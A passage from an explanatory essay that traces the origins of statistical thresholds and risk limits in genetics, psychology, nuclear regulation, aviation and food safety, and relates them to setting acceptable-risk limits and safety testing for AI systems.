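The arithmetic is sound, but it requires both a count of tests and a tolerable overall risk. Geneticists have estimated the number of tests in several ways. Humans turned out to have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and many of the tests overlap because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. A later estimate, which *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* uses, is 150 independent tests per 500,000 letters of DNA, or 900,000 to a million over the whole genome. The original guess was therefore about right, partly by luck. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, shuffled real data to see how often chance produced small p-values. They arrived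 at a cutoff of 7.2×10⁻⁸, which implies about 700,000 tests. *Variants in the FTO and CDKAL1 loci have recessive effects on risk* counts rarer variants too, finds 15 million independent ones and uses a cutoff of 3×10⁻⁹.

All of these estimates change only the number that geneticists divide 0.05 by. If Fisher had preferred 1 percent, the standard would presumably be 1×10⁻⁸.

One group did find a way round the 0.05. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a large British project, started from how plausible a link was beforehand. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, give the general formula:

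odds that a significant result is real = prior odds of an effect × power / significance level.

The consortium assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 and power of 50 percent, and wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a reported link was real. Together, these figures give a significance level of 5×10⁻⁷. The calculation doesn't use the conventional 0.05, but someone still had to decide that odds of 10 to 1 were good enough.

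Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, simulated what happens when geneticists relax the cutoff from 5×10⁻⁸ to 5×10⁻⁷. The looser cutoff produced more true links between variants and traits, but 18 percent of the additional finds were false in studies of about 20,000 people, and 8 percent in studies of more than 120,000. Chen and colleagues recommend the stricter cutoff when each find leads to expensive work, such as breeding a laboratory animal with the variant, and consider the looser one viable when follow-up is cheap. Most geneticists have stayed with 5×10⁻⁸. Adopting it turned a literature full of links that nobody could reproduce into one that largely holds up.

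### Eighty percent power in psychology

The psychologist Jacob Cohen spent much of his career trying to get his colleagues to think about statistical power. In *A Power Primer* (1992), he calls the significance level "a policy", meaning the largest risk of a false positive that a researcher will accept. He proposed 80 percent power as a default for researchers who had no better basis for choosing.

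Cohen judged a false positive to be about four times as serious as a miss, so he accepted a miss rate four times as high as the false positive rate. With a 5 percent false positive rate, that allows a 20 percent chance of missing a real effect, or 80 percent power. He also thought that much higher power would require more participants than most psychologists had the resources to study.

The 80 percent follows from the ratio only when the significance level is 5 percent. At a 1 percent level, the same ratio would require 96 percent power. The ratio was Cohen's impression of how scientists regard the two errors, and he did not measure the harm either one causes. Fisher had defended the same 5 percent level on nearly the opposite view, that a false lead was the less serious mistake.

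Cohen's ratio puts the burden of proof on whoever claims an effect. That is reasonable for a new psychological theory, when the alternative is to keep the accepted view, but backwards when the effect is a danger. If researchers test the hypothesis that a chatbot gives no help with planning an attack, the conventional settings allow a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of a missed danger, as in the second test of the 300 requests. This amounts to treating a false alarm as four times as serious as a missed danger. Anyone who thinks a missed danger is four times as serious as a false alarm should swap the two figures, and for a weapon that could kill thousands, the ratio should surely be higher still.

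### Lower the default or justify each level?

By 2017 psychologists had repeated many published experiments and failed to get the same results. That year, in *Redefine statistical significance*, 72 researchers led by the economist Daniel Benjamin proposed lowering the default p-value cutoff from 0.05 to 0.005 "for claims of new discoveries" (quoted in Bayesian Spectacles). They would call results between the two levels suggestive.

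Their main argument was that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence. Bayarri and colleagues had explained why a year earlier. Under fairly general assumptions, the data can favour a real effect over no effect by at most

1 / (−e × p × ln p),

where e is about 2.718. For p = 0.05 this is about 2.5 to 1, much less than most readers would guess from "1 in 20". The table compares the two levels. Its second row uses the formula for the odds that a significant result is real, with prior odds of 1 to 10.

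| | Level of 0.05 | Level of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest evidence that a result exactly at the cutoff can provide | 2.5 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| Share of significant results that are false, at 80% power | 38% | 6% |
| Participants needed for 80% power | 100 | 170 |
| Power if the study stays at 100 participants | 80% | 50% |

The case for a stricter cutoff is strong where most hypotheses are unlikely to be true. But the argument does not single out 0.005, because how strict the cutoff should be depends on the prior odds. At 80 percent power, a hypothesis that starts at even odds and passes at 0.05 ends up with odds of 16 to 1 in its favor. A hypothesis that starts at 1 to 10 must pass at 0.005 to reach the same odds, and one that starts at 1 to 100 must pass at 0.0005.

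The last row of the table matters most for safety. If researchers test the hypothesis that a system is harmless and can't add participants, tightening the cutoff to 0.005 raises their risk of missing a danger from 20 to 50 percent.

In 2018 the Dutch psychologist Daniël Lakens and 87 colleagues replied with *Justify your alpha*. They argued that no single level suits studies with different aims, prior odds and consequences of error, so researchers should choose and justify a level for each study before they collect data. They also worried that the larger samples needed for a stricter level would take money away from replications.

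Benjamin's group had already conceded that the ideal cutoff varies, and wanted a better default for the many researchers who would use one anyway. Defenders of a default can add that people who set their own cutoff may pick a convenient one, even if they do so in advance. This is a real weakness when the person choosing has a stake in the outcome, as a developer testing its own product does. But a default doesn't solve this problem if it is lenient about the more harmful error.

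Amrhein and colleagues would rather drop cutoffs. They cite a calculation that after a result of p = 0.05, an exact repeat of the study has an 80 percent chance of giving a p-value between 0.00008 and 0.44. With so much variation, repeating a study will often change whether its result passes either cutoff. Their advice to report p-values as graded evidence suits a journal article better than a yes-or-no decision about whether to release a product.

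None of these camps has won, and 0.05 remains the usual default in psychology and medicine, though Chén and colleagues mention one journal, *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, that banned p-values. The proposal to justify each level became easier to follow in 2022, when Lakens and the psychologist Maximilian Maier published practical methods for setting a level. Researchers using these methods state how much worse one type of error is than the other.

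## How did 95 percent enter safety engineering?

Safety engineers use 95 percent to decide whether a machine may run, a more consequential use than Fisher's. Nuclear reactors are a well-documented case. In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, wrote that it had chosen 95 percent mostly because reactor engineers already used it.

### Predicting how hot a damaged reactor gets

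In a water-cooled reactor, uranium fuel pellets sit inside thousands of thin metal tubes, called cladding, and water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so emergency pumps must supply new water before the cladding overheats.

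US rules require each plant's owner to calculate how such an accident would go. A computer program simulates the pressure, water and heat flow, and predicts the highest temperature anywhere in the cladding. The legal limit is 2200°F (1204°C), which is meant to keep the cladding from becoming brittle. Engineers check the programs against experiments on much smaller rigs, most of which heat the rods with electricity, because nobody breaks the main pipe of a full-size reactor as a test. Engineers are also unsure of many inputs, such as the size of the break and how soon the pumps start. *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026) lists 46 uncertain quantities for one class of pipe break.

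The 1974 rules dealt with this uncertainty by prescribing pessimistic assumptions. Later research showed that real temperatures would be far lower than the prescribed method predicted, and that the method was restricting how some plants could operate. According to the NRC's *Item C-4*, a history of the issue, the staff told the commissioners in 1983 that companies could use statistics to justify relaxing any assumptions that the law did not require. In September 1988 the NRC changed the rule to let companies use a realistic calculation, provided they also estimated the uncertainty and showed a "high probability" of staying within the limits.

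Regulators therefore adopted the 95 percent level as part of a relaxation of the rules, giving up some caution in return for a number they could inspect. Mendizábal Sanz (2024) describes this exchange in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book for Spain's nuclear regulator. The old method produced a temperature that almost no real accident would exceed, but nobody knew how rarely that would happen, whereas the new method states the share of accidents that would exceed the temperature it produces.

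### The reason for the number

The new rule did not say how high a "high probability" had to be. The NRC staff supplied a figure the next year in Regulatory Guide 1.157, *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989). Section 4.1 accepts 95 percent, "primarily for consistency with standard engineering practice in regulatory matters involving thermal hydraulics". The staff cite as precedent quantities that the NRC had already accepted at this level, mainly one about boiling on fuel rods.

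This explanation does not compare the harm of exceeding the limit with the cost of a stricter level. The NRC also applied 95 percent to small pipe breaks, although they are more probable than large ones and so might seem to call for more certainty. The staff answered that the danger from a small break depends mainly on whether the equipment works and the operators respond correctly, so errors in the calculation matter much less. That is a fair reason not to worry much about the exact level, but it would justify 90 percent equally well.

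The precedent comes from the problem of keeping nuclear fuel rods cool. Boiling water normally cools a rod very well, because each bubble that leaves the surface makes room for fresh water. If the rod gives off too much heat, steam covers the surface and keeps the water away. Steam carries heat poorly, so the cladding temperature jumps, and the rod may soon fail. Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues explain in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* that engineers guard against this by fitting a formula to experimental data, using it to predict the heat flow at which the jump would occur, and keeping the actual heat flow some way below that.

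How far below the predicted critical heat flow a reactor must run depends on how often the formula is wrong. When Exxon Nuclear proposed a new formula in the early 1980s, based on 714 measurements, it asked for a minimum ratio of 1.17 between the predicted critical heat flow and the actual heat flow. The NRC noted that this ratio gave a 95 percent probability of avoiding the jump in temperature, at 95 percent confidence. The company's existing formula needed a ratio of 1.30 for the same probability and confidence. The new formula allowed a smaller physical margin, presumably because it fitted the experiments better.

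The same pair of numbers appears in the Standard Review Plan, the manual that NRC staff follow to review reactors. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a review of a method from the company NuScale, quotes the manual's two options. Either the hottest rod avoids the jump with 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence, or at least 99.9 percent of all the rods avoid it. Designers of pressurized-water reactors typically use the 95/95 option and designers of boiling-water reactors the 99.9 percent one, although the hazard is much the same.

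The manual's 95/95 criterion interprets a regulation that took effect in 1971 and requires the core to have "appropriate margin". Kaizer and colleagues describe a 1967 draft with very similar wording. Neither the regulation nor the draft contains a percentage, and the 1989 guide cites the practice that followed from the manual. Someone must have first proposed 95 percent for boiling, perhaps because statistical tables already included it, but none of these documents contains a calculation that explains the choice.

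The NRC kept the 95 percent level for the temperature limit, even though that limit covers a different kind of event from the boiling limit. The boiling limit applies to normal operation and to mishaps expected during a plant's life, and a rod that crosses it may survive. The temperature limit applies to a rare accident that could end with a melted core. An engineer could argue for a stricter level in the second case because the harm is greater, or for a looser one because the accident is so unlikely.

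### How one 95 became two

The boiling criterion required both 95 percent probability and 95 percent confidence, but the 1989 guide kept only the probability. If engineers could run the program for every possible combination of inputs, they would know exactly what share of outcomes stays below 2200°F, and the guide requires that share to be at least 95 percent. In practice they have only a limited number of runs, and a confidence level accounts for the chance that those runs are unusually cool.

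The guide allowed a rougher approach to the problem. Engineers could estimate the average and standard deviation of the peak temperature and treat both estimates as exact. If they could justify a normal distribution, they could then add two standard deviations to the average. On one side, that covers 97.7 percent of a normal distribution, while 1.645 standard deviations would cover 95 percent. The NRC meant the extra margin to allow for doubts about the distribution. It added that more detailed techniques might use confidence levels, "which are not required by the above approach".

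Mendizábal Sanz traces the second 95, the confidence level, to the German company GRS. The first complete method for realistic calculations, also published in 1989, replaced the slow computer program with a simpler approximation of it, and its early users generally did not account separately for chance variation in the sample. About ten years later, GRS went back to running the original program. To allow for the small number of runs, it adopted a method by the American statistician Samuel Wilks and set the confidence level at 95 percent. The method became very popular, and regulators then began to demand an explicit pair of numbers. In 2026, Yu and colleagues still described 95/95 as the common choice.

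Wilks's method is simple enough to do by hand once the program has finished:

1. Engineers describe each uncertain input by a probability distribution.
2. They draw a random value for every input, run the program and record the peak temperature.
3. They do this 59 times and take the highest of the 59 temperatures.
4. If the highest is below the limit, the design passes.

Fifty-nine runs are enough because the chance that at least one of them exceeds the temperature that only 5 percent of all possible runs would exceed is just over 95 percent. Each run has a 95 percent chance of staying below it, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95 to the power of 59, or 0.0485. The highest of the 59 can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of that temperature. With 58 runs, the chance that all stay below it would be 0.0510, slightly above the 5 percent limit.

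This is the same calculation as for the 300 clean requests, but with a tolerated failure rate of 5 percent instead of 1 percent. The formula also gives the number of runs for any other pair of confidence level and tolerated failure rate. The result does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the number of uncertain inputs, so 5 uncertain inputs require as many runs as 46.

Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, compare four pairs:

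| Share of outcomes within the limit | Confidence level | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 95% | 99% | 90 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99% | 99% | 459 |

As with the 300 requests, raising confidence takes fewer extra runs than raising coverage. Going from 95 to 99 percent confidence takes 31 more runs, while going from 95 to 99 percent of outcomes covered takes 240 more. Needing only 59 runs is attractive when runs are expensive, which may have helped 95/95 to spread, but almost anyone who could manage 59 runs could have managed 90.

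Reactor engineers set up the test cautiously. Mendizábal Sanz advises testing the hypothesis that the design does not meet the criterion, so that the company has to prove that it does. The 5 percent then limits the chance of accepting a design that does not meet the criterion.

### What if engineers repeat the calculation?

The Hungarian physicists Pál and Makai objected in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (2005) that the 95/95 procedure depends too much on luck, and they developed the objection in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis* (2013). Suppose two teams analyse the same reactor with the same program, and each makes 59 random runs. The second team has a 50 percent chance of getting a higher maximum temperature than the first, because nothing distinguishes the two sets of runs and either is equally likely to contain the hottest one.

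To show how much this can matter, Pál and Makai replaced the reactor program with random numbers from a skewed distribution. The highest of the first 59 numbers was about 45. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times and got maxima between 22 and 132. Only 234 of these were above 45, because the first maximum happened to be high. They think a safety analysis should give roughly the same result each time it's repeated, and that this one doesn't.

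The procedure still worked as intended. Five percent of the numbers exceeded 27.7, and about 940 of the 1,000 maxima were above that value, close to the 952 that the theory predicts. A 95/95 criterion guarantees that the maximum is usually high enough, but two teams can still get different maxima.

Disagreement still matters when a licence depends on the result. In their earlier paper, Pál and Makai imagine a legal limit of 40 for the same distribution. Only 0.9 percent of outcomes exceed 40, so the plant easily meets the 95 percent requirement. Yet all 59 runs stay below 40 only about 60 percent of the time, and two teams would reach opposite verdicts almost half the time. A company that failed would have a reason to try again with new random numbers. For a plant that just misses the requirement, one attempt has about a 5 percent chance of passing, but five attempts have a 22 percent chance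 of at least one pass. Regulators therefore need to know about every attempt, just as physicists need to know how many places their colleagues have searched for a bump.

Pál and Makai also object that 59 runs support other pairs besides 95/95. By the same formula, the runs justify a claim about 98 percent of outcomes at 70 percent confidence, or about 99 percent at 45 percent confidence, so 95/95 is not a property of the reactor. The 300 refusals allowed the same trade-off.

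One answer to the complaint about luck is to make more runs and use a lower-ranked result instead of the highest. The second-highest of 93 runs, the third-highest of 124 and the fourth-highest of 153 also satisfy 95/95. Hallee and Metzroth, of Idaho National Laboratory, tested several versions on a normal distribution. On average, the highest of 59 runs was 41 percent above the true 95 percent point, and the fourth-highest of 153 was 21 percent above it. They found that using a lower-ranked result did the most to make answers accurate and repeatable, and they recommended 153 runs for the laboratory's own safety analyses.

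In the imaginary plant with a limit of 40, the change raises the chance of passing from 60 percent to about 95 percent. A plant that breaks the 95 percent requirement still has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The 95/95 label fixes only that 5 percent maximum. A regulator who asks only for 95/95 leaves the company to choose the test's power, which is the chance that a plant meeting the requirement will pass.

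Pál and Makai propose counting the runs that stay within the limit and allowing a few failures if the total is large enough, for example 99 successes in 100 runs. When no failures occur, this is the same test as Wilks's, so the improvement comes from the extra runs. Counting has one clear advantage, which is that it can cover several limits together. Regulators also limit how much the cladding may oxidise and how much hydrogen it may release, and a run can be counted as a success only if it stays within all of these limits.

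### Metals, cracks, software and chips

Engineers in other fields have settled on different numbers. The last column of the table gives the smallest test that meets each level if nothing fails. For failure rates, it gives the failure-free hours needed as a multiple of one divided by the target rate. For example, showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in a million hours takes 3 million hours without a failure.

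| Use | What must hold | Confidence level | Smallest clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling | 95% of outcomes within the limit | 95% | 59 runs |
| Aircraft metals, A-basis | 99% of specimens at least this strong | 95% | 299 specimens |
| Aircraft metals, B-basis | 90% of specimens at least this strong | 95% | 29 specimens |
| Crack detection | inspectors find 90% of cracks of a given size | 95% | 29 cracks |
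| Safety software | failure rate below target | 95% or 99% | 3.0 or 4.6 times |
| Safety hardware | failure rate below target | 70% or 90% | 1.2 or 2.3 times |
| Semiconductors | failure rate below the stated figure | often 60% | 0.9 times |

Aircraft designers take the strength of metals from a handbook, whose rules Rubadue (2015) summarises in *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)*. At least 99 percent of specimens should equal or exceed an A-basis strength, and at least 90 percent a B-basis strength, both with 95 percent confidence. US airworthiness rules require the 99 percent level where the failure of a single part would make a component lose its structural integrity. They accept 90 percent where neighbouring parts could take over the load. An A-basis value needs 299 specimens if statisticians assume nothing about how strengths are distributed. If a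 standard curve fits, 100 specimens are enough for either value, but they must come from ten separate melts of the metal. That is more than three times the minimum for a B-basis value, partly because strength varies from one producer to another.

Inspectors who look for cracks in aircraft and spacecraft commonly use a standard called 90/95. They determine, with 95 percent confidence, how large a crack must be for them to find it at least 90 percent of the time. The traditional demonstration is to find 29 cracks out of 29. An inspector who finds only 90 percent of such cracks would find all 29 with a probability of 0.9 to the power of 29, or about 0.047. The standard permits a sizeable risk of missing any one crack, so a safe design cannot depend on a single inspection.

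IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as the controls that shut down an overheating chemical plant, uses several confidence levels. The part on hardware allows failure-rate data at 70 percent confidence, but designers who use field experience to justify having fewer backup components need more than 90 percent confidence that the system meets its target. An annex on software already in use shows how to calculate how much failure-free operation is needed for 95 or 99 percent confidence.

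Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) examine that annex in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. In a footnote they decline to endorse 95 and 99 percent for general use, since other levels might suit a particular case. Their main complaint is that developers simply "put in the numbers". They describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a critical product and has a record of 100 million failure-free hours. The target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Meeting it would take 30 million failure-free hours at 95 percent confidence and 46 million at 99 percent, so on paper the client has more than enough for either level.

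The calculation is valid only if future inputs arrive with exactly the same frequencies as past ones and someone noticed every past failure. Ladkin and Littlewood give examples of how easily these conditions can fail. Some programs have a hidden maintenance mode that ordinary users never trigger, so their records contain no failures from it, but a new application might send the input that switches it on. In another case, developers assured assessors that the software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent would have required about 50 percent more hours without revealing either problem.

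Even these two critics explain 95 percent confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target, an interpretation Neyman ruled out.

Semiconductor makers often quote failure rates at 60 percent confidence. With no failures in 10 million hours of testing, they can report an upper bound of 92 failures per billion hours. At 95 percent confidence, the same test gives an upper bound of 300. Both figures are correct, but a buyer comparing a chip quoted at 60 percent with one quoted at 95 percent could think the first is three times as reliable, even though the evidence for both is identical.

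### Stakes, price or habit?

The stakes explain some of this variation, most clearly in aircraft metals. A part with no backup must meet a stricter standard than one with a backup. But designers raise only the share of specimens that must meet it, from 90 to 99 percent, and keep the confidence level at 95 percent for both. They adjust how much risk to accept without reconsidering how sure they need to be. Reactor regulators used the same share as well as the same confidence level for likely and unlikely pipe breaks.

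The expense of collecting data probably explains some of the looser levels. A chipmaker moving from 60 to 95 percent confidence would need more than three times as many failure-free hours to support the same claim, and a designer of safety hardware moving from 70 to 95 percent would need two and a half times as many. Expense also makes testing on 29 cracks more appealing than testing on 299. But it doesn't explain why metallurgy, crack inspection and reactor cooling all settled on 95 percent confidence, since the cost of a test and the harm from a mistake differ so much among them. Habit is a better explanation, and the NRC acknowledged this for reactors.

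Using 95 percent out of habit can still be harmless if there are other protections. The 95 percent requirement for reactor cooling applies only after a pipe has broken, and plants differ in how many of their pumps are likely to work at that moment. Yu and colleagues calculated what would happen with different sets of pumps. They used a limit of 600°C, about half the usual one, because their model was too coarse to pick up local hot spots. With only the low-pressure pumps working, the cladding had an 83 percent probability of staying below this limit, which would fail a 95 percent requirement. But that combination of pumps had a probability of only 0.12 percent, and over all the combinations the cladding stayed within the limit 99.98 percent of the time. An AI developer who borrows 95/95 needs to ask whether dangerous requests are similarly rare and whether other safeguards would prevent harm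 if the model failed to refuse. If people make the dangerous request every day and the model's refusal is the only barrier, a 5 percent failure rate means harm in one out of twenty such requests.

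## Where do figures for acceptable risk come from?

An AI developer who finds a 5 percent failure rate too high has to decide how much risk to tolerate, and no confidence level can settle that. Regulators in other fields have chosen much smaller figures. US agencies often treat a chemical as a negligible hazard if it adds less than one in a million to a person's lifetime chance of cancer. Aircraft designers aim to keep each kind of catastrophic system failure below one per billion flight hours. People who propose limits for AI often cite such figures as precedents, although measurement played only a small part in setting those figures.

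### One in a million

In 1958 the US Congress barred food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the amount. Congress later made an exception for drugs given to farm animals, provided that inspectors could find "no residue" of the drug in the food. Every chemical test misses amounts below some limit, so in practice the limit of the test became the safety standard. Rodricks (2019), in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, recalls working under this system at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He thought the system made no sense, because the agency might permit more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one if the potent one was harder to detect.

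Mantel and Bryan (1961) had already proposed an alternative in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*. They pointed out that no experiment can show that a risk is zero, and that insisting on zero may let large risks through. For example, a regulator might accept a substance because none of 100 mice developed tumors, even though that result cannot rule out a risk of 4.5 percent. They proposed setting a tolerable risk instead, and suggested defining "virtual safety" as a risk of 1 in 100 million. They called such definitions arbitrary. Mantel later said of the figure, "We just pulled it out of a hat," according to Kelly (1991) in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*.

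Showing a risk that small directly would take about 460 million tumour-free mice, so Mantel and Bryan worked down from high doses:

1. Researchers give a group of mice a dose of the chemical and count the tumours.
2. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the tumour risk at that dose. Mantel and Bryan used 99 percent confidence, which gives 4.5 percent for no tumours in 100 mice.
3. They assume a curve for how quickly the risk falls as the dose falls. Mantel and Bryan chose a shallow one, to avoid understating the risk at low doses.
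4. They follow the curve down to a risk of 1 in 100 million. In this example, the "safe" dose is 1/8,300 of the dose tested.

Only the tumour count is measured. Regulators choose the tolerated risk, the confidence level and the curve, and they must also assume that people respond much as mice do.

In 1973 the FDA proposed adopting this method with a figure of 1 in 100 million, but its final rule of 1977 used 1 in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings*, a set of notes on the FDA's published notices, quotes the agency's reasons. The agency had come to think the original figure "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health". It wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase the risk of cancer, so that companies could still sell the drugs. Outsiders had suggested levels from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The agency admitted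 that choosing between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million was hard, and said it took the stricter figure to protect health. Rodricks, who took part in the discussions, credits the proposal to the agency's chief lawyer, Peter Barton Hutt, and calls the number a policy choice.

The choice of curve matters as much as the hundredfold relaxation in acceptable risk. Other researchers showed that Mantel and Bryan's curve could understate the risk at low doses, and the FDA replaced it with a straight line, on which halving the dose halves the risk. The table shows how many times smaller than the tested dose a "safe" dose must be when none of 100 mice develop tumours. All the figures use the 99 percent bound.

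| Tolerated lifetime risk | Mantel and Bryan's curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 8,300 | 4.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,100 | 45,000 |

Extrapolating in a straight line to a risk of 1 in a million gives a limit about five times as strict as Mantel and Bryan's original method, even though the stated risk is a hundred times higher. Researchers can't determine by experiment which curve is right, because the risks are too small to observe.

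The FDA's 1987 version of the rule also fixed a confidence level. *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule*, another set of notes, describes drawing a line from the upper 95 percent confidence limit down to zero. In the example of 100 mice, using 95 percent instead of 99 percent would raise the permitted dose by about half, which is small compared with the changes in the table.

The Justice Department later concluded that the law did not support defining "no residue" as an amount that poses a one-in-a-million risk. *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* explains that the FDA therefore deleted that definition. But the version of *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987) in force in August 2026 still requires a company's test to be able to detect the amount that corresponds to a one-in-a-million risk.

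The figure also spread to pesticides and hazardous waste sites. When Kelly, a toxicology consultant, asked officials in 1991 where it came from, none at the agencies using it knew. One suggestion was that it came from the chance of being hit by lightning. Kelly argues that the FDA meant one in a million as "essentially zero", a level below which it need not investigate further, and that other agencies mistook it for the most risk anyone should accept. Kelly compares this to a highway speed limit of one mile per hour.

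Kelly's complaint has some merit for waste sites, where reaching a risk of 1 in a million can be very expensive. Federal rules in 1990 made that figure only a starting point, within a range that extends to 1 in 10,000. But the FDA's intentions were less clear than Kelly suggests, since its 1979 notice called the figure an "acceptable risk level". Today agencies often use both ends of the range. *The meat processing exposome in Africa*, a 2026 review, describes the usual practice as treating risks below 1 in a million as negligible, risks up to 1 in 10,000 as acceptable, and anything higher as unacceptable.

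### One in a billion flight hours

The aviation figure has a better starting point, because it began with how often aircraft crashed. In the 1960s British officials had to decide how reliable the systems on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, should be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts their reasoning in *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

1. Officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
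2. They estimated that about 10 percent of these accidents resulted from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, which makes one per 10 million hours. They decided that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than that.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share of the total.

The result is

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

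The accident rate came from experience, rounded to the nearest power of ten, and the 10 percent was a rough estimate. Officials assumed a hundred failure conditions because they had found it impractical to add up every hazard on the aircraft. If they had assumed a thousand, the target would have been one in 10 billion. They also chose the existing accident rate as their ceiling, a choice that crash records alone could not justify, because passengers might reasonably want a lower rate.

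The FAA keeps the one-in-a-billion figure because aircraft designed under its rules have proved acceptably safe in service. This record is better support than the original arithmetic, but it is evidence for the rules as a whole. Designers must also ensure that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe. A calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. An AI developer who borrowed the number without the design rules would probably leave out the more important part.

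Engineers in other industries also tolerate less risk when the potential harm is greater. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects many of their limits. US building standards allow a yearly chance of about 1 in 8,000 that a storage shed fails gradually, but only 1 in 10 million that a hospital suffers a sudden collapse that spreads. The list also includes particle physics' threshold of five standard deviations, which doesn't belong there because it has nothing to do with how much harm is tolerable.

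### Limits for AI

People cite a precedent for AI from the Second World War, when physicists planning the atomic bomb considered whether its heat could endanger everyone by starting a runaway nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck discussed this with Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, and reported in a 1959 article that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. According to her article, the calculated chance was slightly lower.

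Compton's number is a weak precedent. It reached the public second-hand, years after the event, and the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, maintained that ignition was impossible. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy such a reaction would produce with the energy it would lose, which yields a margin of safety rather than a probability. Even if Buck's account is accurate, it gives no reason for choosing three in a million over some other figure.

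In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues used games of deception and debate to study how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They proposed that developers follow Compton's practice of estimating the danger before going ahead. Developers would estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of very powerful AI, which Tegmark has put above 90 percent. A Compton constant estimates the risk but does not set a limit on it.

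Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that if regulators demand a very low probability of a nuclear meltdown, they should demand a still lower one for human extinction. In interviews he has suggested a limit of around one in 100 million a year.

Russell's figure amounts to about 80 expected deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. Over a 70-year life, each person's risk would add up to about 1 in 1.4 million, close to the FDA's limit for a drug residue in beef. Extinction would also rule out all later generations, and anyone who thinks this makes it worse than the same expected number of separate deaths should want a stricter limit. Nuclear experts have made this kind of adjustment for large accidents. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the British expert F. R. Farmer proposed a limit in 1967 that was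 tighter for catastrophes, because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

AI developers and lawmakers have mostly specified which harms are severe enough to guard against, without saying how unlikely those harms must be. OpenAI and Anthropic define the harms that their safety frameworks are meant to prevent. SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, also defines the harms it is meant to prevent, as did New York's RAISE Act in the version that legislators passed in June 2025.

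| Source | Harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, as reported in 1959 | Everyone dies | 3 in a million, once |
| Russell | Human extinction | About 1 in 100 million a year |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No number |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No number |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
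| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable" |

The companies' definitions start at thousands of deaths, while California's starts at just over 50 deaths or injuries. But a lower threshold does not necessarily make a rule stricter. A company that tolerated a one-in-a-million chance of 5,000 deaths would accept far less expected harm than one that tolerated a 1 percent chance of 50 deaths.

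The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also sets no figure for acceptable risk. It asks developers to set their own criteria, which they may express as model capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) still found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced AI, and listed problems at every stage, from setting criteria to deciding which risks to accept.

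### Can a limit bind if nobody can estimate the risk?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue for stating a probability as well as a harm. A risk threshold might say that an AI system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it found was acceptable. It also helps companies and regulators spend money on safety consistently, because they can compare different dangers on one scale.

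The main objection to a risk limit is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI well enough to tell whether a system exceeds it. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. They also worry that a limit would reward companies for producing low estimates, and Zamalloa-Chion warns against rules that encourage "fake low probabilities".

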